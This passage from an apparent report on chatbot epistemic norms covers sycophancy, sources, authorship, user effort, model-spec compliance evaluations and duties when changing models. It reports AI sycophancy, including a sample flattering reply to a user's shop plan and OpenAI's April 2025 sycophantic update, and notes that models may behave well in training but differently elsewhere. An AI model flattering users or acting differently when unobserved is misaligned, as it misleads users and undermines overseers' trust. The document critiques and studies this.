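| Users can see which ideas were theirs | Confusion about who thought of what | Ownership |
| The chatbot asks for effort where judgement matters | Belief offloading and loss of skill | Ownership and skill |
| The company announces changes to a system people rely on | Trust in a version that no longer exists | Calibrated trust |

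A chatbot should not fit its answers to what a user hopes to hear, because the user learns nothing from its agreement if it would have agreed whether or not they were right. Users can still change an answer by supplying evidence, and the chatbot can use a gentler tone with someone who is upset.

Traceable sources let a layperson check the same signs she would use to judge a human expert, such as a good track record or the agreement of other experts. They also show her when two answers rest on the same web page. A link helps only if the page supports the claim. If the model has no source, the chatbot should make that clear.

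Zindulka and colleagues found that people claimed most of a chatbot's ideas as their own once they had put them into their own words. A dated record of who introduced each argument would make authorship visible and prevent much of this confusion. It could not settle every case, since people sometimes recognise a suggestion as the thought they were struggling to express.

The norm of asking users for effort needs the tightest limits. Otto should not have to pass a test before he reads his own notebook, and someone who asks how long eggs keep usually just wants the number. Effort is worth asking for when the answer depends on the user's own values, when other people will expect her to defend it, or when she is trying to learn. Difficulty alone is not a sufficient reason, because the user's own attempt at a hard question may be much worse than the chatbot's.

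Advance notice matters because a user's evidence about reliability concerns a particular version.

All five norms make sense even if a chatbot is only a tool. But showing sources and asking users for effort both discourage them from automatically endorsing the chatbot's answers, so if a chatbot follows the norms well, the case for counting it as part of its user's mind is weaker.

### One reply under three norms

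Suppose Nadia has spent several evenings planning her second shop with the chatbot. The plan assumes a rent of £2,000 a month, other fixed costs of £6,000, and sales of £18,000, of which she keeps 40p in the pound after paying for ingredients. She writes that she is excited and asks whether the shop will make a profit. A sycophantic reply might be:

> What a great plan! A shop by the station will attract commuters all day, and your rye bread already has loyal fans. You should be in profit within the year.

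Three of the norms would replace it with something like this:

- Independence from her hopes: "On these figures, the shop would lose about £800 a month. It needs sales of £20,000 to break even, and the plan assumes £18,000."
- Traceable sources: "The rent comes from the letting agent's listing, linked here. I have no source for the 40p, so please check it against your accounts."
- Visible authorship: "The second shop was your idea. I suggested the station and the £18,000 last Tuesday, so my using that figure again does not confirm it."

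The sentence about authorship may help her most, because by now she may think of the £18,000 as her own estimate. The new reply is more than twice as long as the old reply and much less pleasant to read, so a company that judged them by users' ratings might well choose the old one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), some of its rules are fixed and others are defaults that users can change. A user can change the chatbot's tone through her writing style alone, but the chatbot should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed. This is close to the norm about hopes, since sounding hopeful is not an instruction. It also leaves users free to ask for a one-sided case. According to OpenAI's *Model Release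 Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are a particular danger when a chatbot elaborates a mistaken belief.

OpenAI also promises never to use the standing instructions that accompany conversations in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time in the app that does not benefit them. The promise about standing instructions does not cover other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. It also would not have prevented the sycophantic update of April 2025, which was unintentional and came from training.

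Anthropic's comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), says that Claude's helpfulness should come from care for people and not from a drive to please. Anthropic wants Claude to express calibrated confidence, avoid flattery and manipulation, and not encourage reliance that the user would reject on reflection. Users may accept some kinds of reliance, such as asking for code they don't want to learn how to write.

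People can sensibly decide which skills to keep by reflecting on their reliance on chatbots, because they usually know whether they want to learn something. Reflection helps less with false beliefs, because people may approve of the reliance that misled them. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, most people who had adopted distorted beliefs showed no regret.

Both documents mainly concern the model. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec does not describe the whole product, which includes features such as memory. Showing users who wrote what and telling them about changes depend largely on the software around the model, so promises about a model's honesty do little to ensure either.

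### Whether the models comply

Neither company claims that its models comply fully. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind the document, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and miss situations that arise only in real use. Models can also behave well in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic likewise warns in *Claude’s new constitution* that Claude's replies may not always follow the constitution.

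OpenAI has tested how well its own models follow its Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short test conversations with the help of AI models and had a researcher review each one. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the replies from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the improvement may be due to changes in the Model Spec since OpenAI trained the older models.

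These figures are weak evidence about any single norm, because the test covers 225 clauses with fewer than three conversations each. It also gives trivial and serious lapses the same weight, and it uses simple, everyday requests, whereas co-authored beliefs often develop over long conversations. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers followed published rules, again using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores for avoiding political manipulation. Both companies have since replaced these models.

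Targeted tests are more informative. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, users' stated opinions often swayed Claude Sonnet 5 but had little effect on Opus 5, so the norm about hopes seems technically achievable, though some models fall short of it. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence about whether models follow their developers' documents. Publishing how often models change their answers, broken down by type of question and by how the user applies pressure, would fill one of these gaps.

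### Asking users to think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interface designs meant to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. They had 199 people choose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI system. One design asked people to make their own choice before they saw the advice. Others made them wait for the advice or click to see it. As a group, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. The people most likely to accept a bad answer may therefore gain least from such designs.

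A system can also ask the user whether a conclusion follows from a statement, instead of telling her that it does not. Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested this with 204 people in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), using statements on socially divisive subjects. People recognised flawed reasoning better when they received questions than when they received explanations or no help. The system was always right about where the flaw lay, so the result does not show that questions protect people from a system that is wrong. A badly chosen question could misdirect attention just as a bad explanation could.

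Both methods still give the user the system's view in some form. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, examined what happens when people have to reach a verdict largely by themselves. They asked 961 adults in the United States to judge whether the evidence supported or refuted various claims, or was insufficient, and divided them into four groups:

- Summary: people saw a verdict from the Althea fact-checking system, together with its evidence and sources.
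- Exploratory: people chose which checks Althea should run, such as looking into a source or finding arguments on each side, and gave provisional judgements along the way.
- Self-search: people checked the claim themselves with whatever websites or tools they would normally use.
- Unrelated news: people read other news and did no checking.

About ten days later, the researchers tested everyone who returned on new claims, without Althea.

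| Group | Correct immediately afterwards | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Althea helped a great deal while people were using it, but left them no better at judging new claims than people who had only read the news. The corrections also faded, with accuracy on claims they had already seen falling from about 85% to about 58% in both Althea groups. People who had searched for themselves did worse at first but much better later.

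If these figures reflected the methods alone, someone who always relied on the summaries would be right 84.0% of the time with Althea and 60.8% without it. Someone who always checked for herself would be right 73.2% of the time when she could search and 77.1% when she could not. Checking would therefore give more correct answers overall only if she had to judge more than about 40% of claims without help.

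The Self-search group's later advantage may be overstated. The researchers recruited this group separately, after randomly assigning participants to the other three, and only 46% of it returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the others. Those who returned may have been the most capable, although Churina and colleagues report that the advantage survives a worst-case adjustment. The group also had the benefit of practising without Althea, as it would later be tested.

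The Exploratory group is also not a clean test of leaving the verdict to the user, because the paper first describes that mode as withholding a verdict and later as delivering one after guided review. The group's results show that choosing the checks was not enough to teach people to judge new claims, but not what would have happened if Althea had supplied the evidence without ever reaching a conclusion.

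### What friction costs

The Self-search group rated its follow-up session 3.5 out of 5, while other sessions averaged 4.4 or more. In interviews with eight other people, Churina and colleagues found that many gave up unaided checking within five minutes, and one said that an early version of Althea took much longer than Google. If an interface requires more effort than people are willing to give, they may switch to another chatbot.

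Extra effort can also make people less accurate. The Self-search group was at first about 11 percentage points less accurate than the Summary group, which would matter a lot to someone deciding that day whether to take a medicine. Churina and colleagues also cite evidence from a 2024 study by Kevin Aslett and colleagues that searching online to evaluate misinformation can increase people's belief in it. Telling users to do their own research is therefore poor advice unless they can recognise good evidence.

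The timing of a chatbot's request for effort also matters. If a user states her opinion first, she has something to compare with the answer, but a sycophantic model can then fit its answer to her opinion. A safer design would store her opinion and withhold it from the model until the model had answered. This design deserves its own trial, comparing users whose opinions reach the model before it answers with users whose opinions do not.

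### Trustworthy systems or well-regulated pairs

Two wider proposals differ over what developers should try to improve. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, concentrate on the AI system and the institutions around it. Writing from Google DeepMind and Google Research, they argue that a system on which people rely for knowledge needs three properties:

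- Competence: it meets agreed standards in each subject before wide release, and can tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation.
- Falsifiability: it sets out its evidence and reasoning so that others can show it to be wrong, and identifies what would overturn its conclusion.
- Virtuous behaviour: it is truthful, open about the limits of its knowledge and ready to revise its claims.

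A chatbot can go further than supplying a link by making its claims falsifiable. For example, it could tell Nadia that its forecast of a loss would no longer hold if monthly sales passed £20,000. She could then test the forecast against a few weeks of trading at a market stall, without judging the chatbot's general reliability.

For measures outside the system, Marchal and colleagues recommend teaching people to question AI output and labelling each statement to show how well supported it is. They also want public logs of important model updates and "knowledge sanctuaries", which are human-checked collections of foundational knowledge that libraries and universities would protect. Users and developers could then check a chatbot against sources that other chatbots had not written.

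Proponents of these norms acknowledge that their aims sometimes conflict. Users may find an unrequested opposing view pedantic, and they may ignore long explanations or trust the system too much because of them. A model's explanation of its reasoning may also be a plausible account composed afterwards. If so, a detailed explanation would make the system look more open to correction than it is.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, focus instead on the user and the AI system together. They call their approach cognitive co-regulation, meaning that each shapes the other's thinking and neither fully controls the result. They see the danger as unstructured delegation, where people stop evaluating claims themselves and no new practice replaces that work. They recommend that systems justify their claims, signal uncertainty, offer varied sources and prompt users to verify answers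 when the stakes are high.

Marchal and colleagues would accept most of that list, so the disagreement is mainly about where to look for failures. Sycophancy is some reason to study the user and chatbot together, because an evaluator can detect it only by comparing the chatbot's answers with the user's beliefs.

Gutoreva and colleagues also draw on a distinction between two mistakes in delegation. A person can rely on a system too often or too seldom, or rely on it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Take a doctor who is right in 36% of hard cases and a system that is right in 83%. If she overruled the system in 17% of those cases, chosen at random, she would overrule it as often as it was wrong, but the pair would be right only about 75% of the time. Prompts to think harder will help her only if they appear in cases where the system is likely to be wrong.

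The proposal is weaker on measurement. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest tracking how closely the user's decisions are related to the system's, or how far the user's conclusions differ from the system's suggestions. A user and a sycophantic chatbot would match closely, but so would a sensible doctor and an accurate diagnostic system. Frequent disagreement could show independence or bad judgement. Either measure would need to be combined with a record of who was right. Gutoreva and colleagues accept that nobody has yet validated the framework directly.

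They also claim that constraining an external system cannot achieve safety. This seems too strong, because some external constraints plainly help. If a developer stops rewarding a model for flattery, users benefit even if they have never heard of sycophancy and do nothing to regulate their own thinking. Co-regulation works better as an addition to such measures, since training cannot identify which skills a particular user wants to keep.

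### The objection from liberty

The title of Gutoreva and colleagues' framework, "AI as Part of Self", raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to redesign a chatbot. If it is part of someone, a company that alters it may be interfering with her. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, develop this objection. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A resource that someone can always reach, and that plays the role of an internal process, may be part of her thinking.
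2. For some people, a chatbot may be such a resource.
3. People have a right to cognitive liberty, which includes control over their own thinking and freedom from interference with it.
4. A company or regulator that restricts or alters the chatbot may therefore be intervening in a person's thinking, and owes her a justification and some way to consent or object.

Bye and Kuhlmann argue that even if the chatbot is only scaffolding, and not part of the user's mind, disrupting a working environment for thought requires a justification in proportion to what the user loses. Cutting a climber's rope is serious even though the rope is not part of the climber.

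Their main concern is with people who have long, personal exchanges with chatbots, including many autistic and other neurodivergent users. Some find it easier to think with a partner that does not tire and has no facial expressions to interpret. Companies and regulators often treat such use as a symptom of confusion. They add reminders to take a break, discourage emotional reliance or move sensitive conversations to another model. When users object, others may take the objection as a sign of unhealthy attachment.

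Bye and Kuhlmann's main example is the retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users and caused a public backlash. Users said they knew what they had been talking to and had lost something that mattered to them, but commentators cited their reaction as proof of dangerous dependence. Most people in Mehta and colleagues' study of delusions had also mainly used GPT-4o. A company can have good reason to withdraw a model that helps many people, and those people can still fairly object to how the company did it.

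Users are probably the best judges of whether a chatbot helps them organise their thoughts. They are less reliable judges of whether it has misled them, since people rarely notice slanted suggestions and often rate sycophantic replies as fair. Bye and Kuhlmann are right that companies should examine what users gain before restricting it, but companies need more evidence than users' own reports.

The argument also applies more strongly to some parts of a chatbot than to others. Notes that a user wrote or approved can reasonably be said to hold some of her beliefs, so deleting or rewriting them comes closest to interfering with her mind. The case is much weaker for the model's tendency to agree with her, because the company's training produced it and she may not know it exists.

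### Influence that users can see and refuse

The natural reply to the objection is that the provider already shapes the user's thinking through its choice of training data, tone, memory system and standing instructions. No version of the chatbot is free of the provider's influence, and keeping a sycophantic model is as much a choice as replacing it. Bye and Kuhlmann themselves make a related point when they criticise companion apps that cultivate attachment for profit.

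This reply shows that a simple rule against interference fails, but it does not entitle a provider to do whatever it likes. Having steered someone for a year does not give a company permission to steer her further. A better test is whether a change leaves the user more or less able to judge for herself. Removing flattery lets her learn something from the chatbot's agreement. Secretly adding a sponsor's museum to Otto's list of favourite places makes him less able to judge for himself, even if he never notices.

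Notice, consent and user control each answer part of the objection, and each has limits.

Notifying users of changes is the easiest norm to adopt, and it respects them whether or not a chatbot is part of anyone's mind. But a notice works only if people see and understand it. Cloud-Otto received an email about his app's new terms and did not read it properly. A short message in the conversation when the change first affected an answer would have served him better. Even then, knowing about an influence may not remove it. Cheng and colleagues found that a reply from an AI system still influenced people who had been told where it came from.

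Consent is stronger in principle, but a user who depends on a chatbot for her work will probably accept any terms if refusing means losing it immediately. Requiring everyone's consent would also let one user's refusal delay the repair of a fault that harms others. And the case of the Truetemp who paid for his implant shows that consent cannot make a careless belief well founded. Companies should seek consent for changes that mainly concern one person, such as storing new kinds of information about her or rewriting her notes.

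User control can accommodate differences that a single default would ignore. Nadia might want questions and counterarguments when she plans her business but quick answers when she bakes. An autistic user might turn off reminders that break her concentration. OpenAI's rule that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity suggests a sensible limit on this control. A user may ask for encouragement or the best case for one side, but the chatbot should then label the reply as something she requested, so that she does not later mistake it for an independent opinion.

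### Changing or withdrawing a service

A company that invites people to rely on its chatbot takes on some duties when it changes or closes the chatbot, and current practice meets some of them. OpenAI's release notes for 28 May 2026 describe a new style for GPT-5.5 Instant, the retirement of two older models and the removal of canvas, a writing and coding feature that paying users could keep for a limited time through older models. But release notes reach mainly the people who look for them. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025, it also said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would keep the current text online but would not write a blog post about every later update.

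Users most need to know how a change to a chatbot affects the things they rely on. Nadia cannot tell from a notice of "improved response style" whether the chatbot now agrees with her more often or selects her notes differently. A more useful notice would give the results of the same tests before and after the change, including a test of how often users' opinions alter the answers.

The duties should also vary with what the user stands to lose:

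- Saved notes: the company should return them word for word, mark any that its software wrote or altered, and let the user take them elsewhere in a form she can read.
- A model she has learned to judge: the company should keep the old version available for a time beside the new one, so that she can put the same questions to both.
- A long-running conversation: the company should let her keep the full text, because a summary may drop the steps by which she reached her view.

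Running an old model alongside its replacement costs money and prolongs any harm the old model does. Companies should therefore make urgent repairs first and explain them immediately afterwards. OpenAI was right to begin withdrawing its sycophantic update within days, without waiting for users to agree. But when a company retires a model because of cost or low use, it can choose the date, so it has little excuse for not giving people time to copy their notes and test a replacement.
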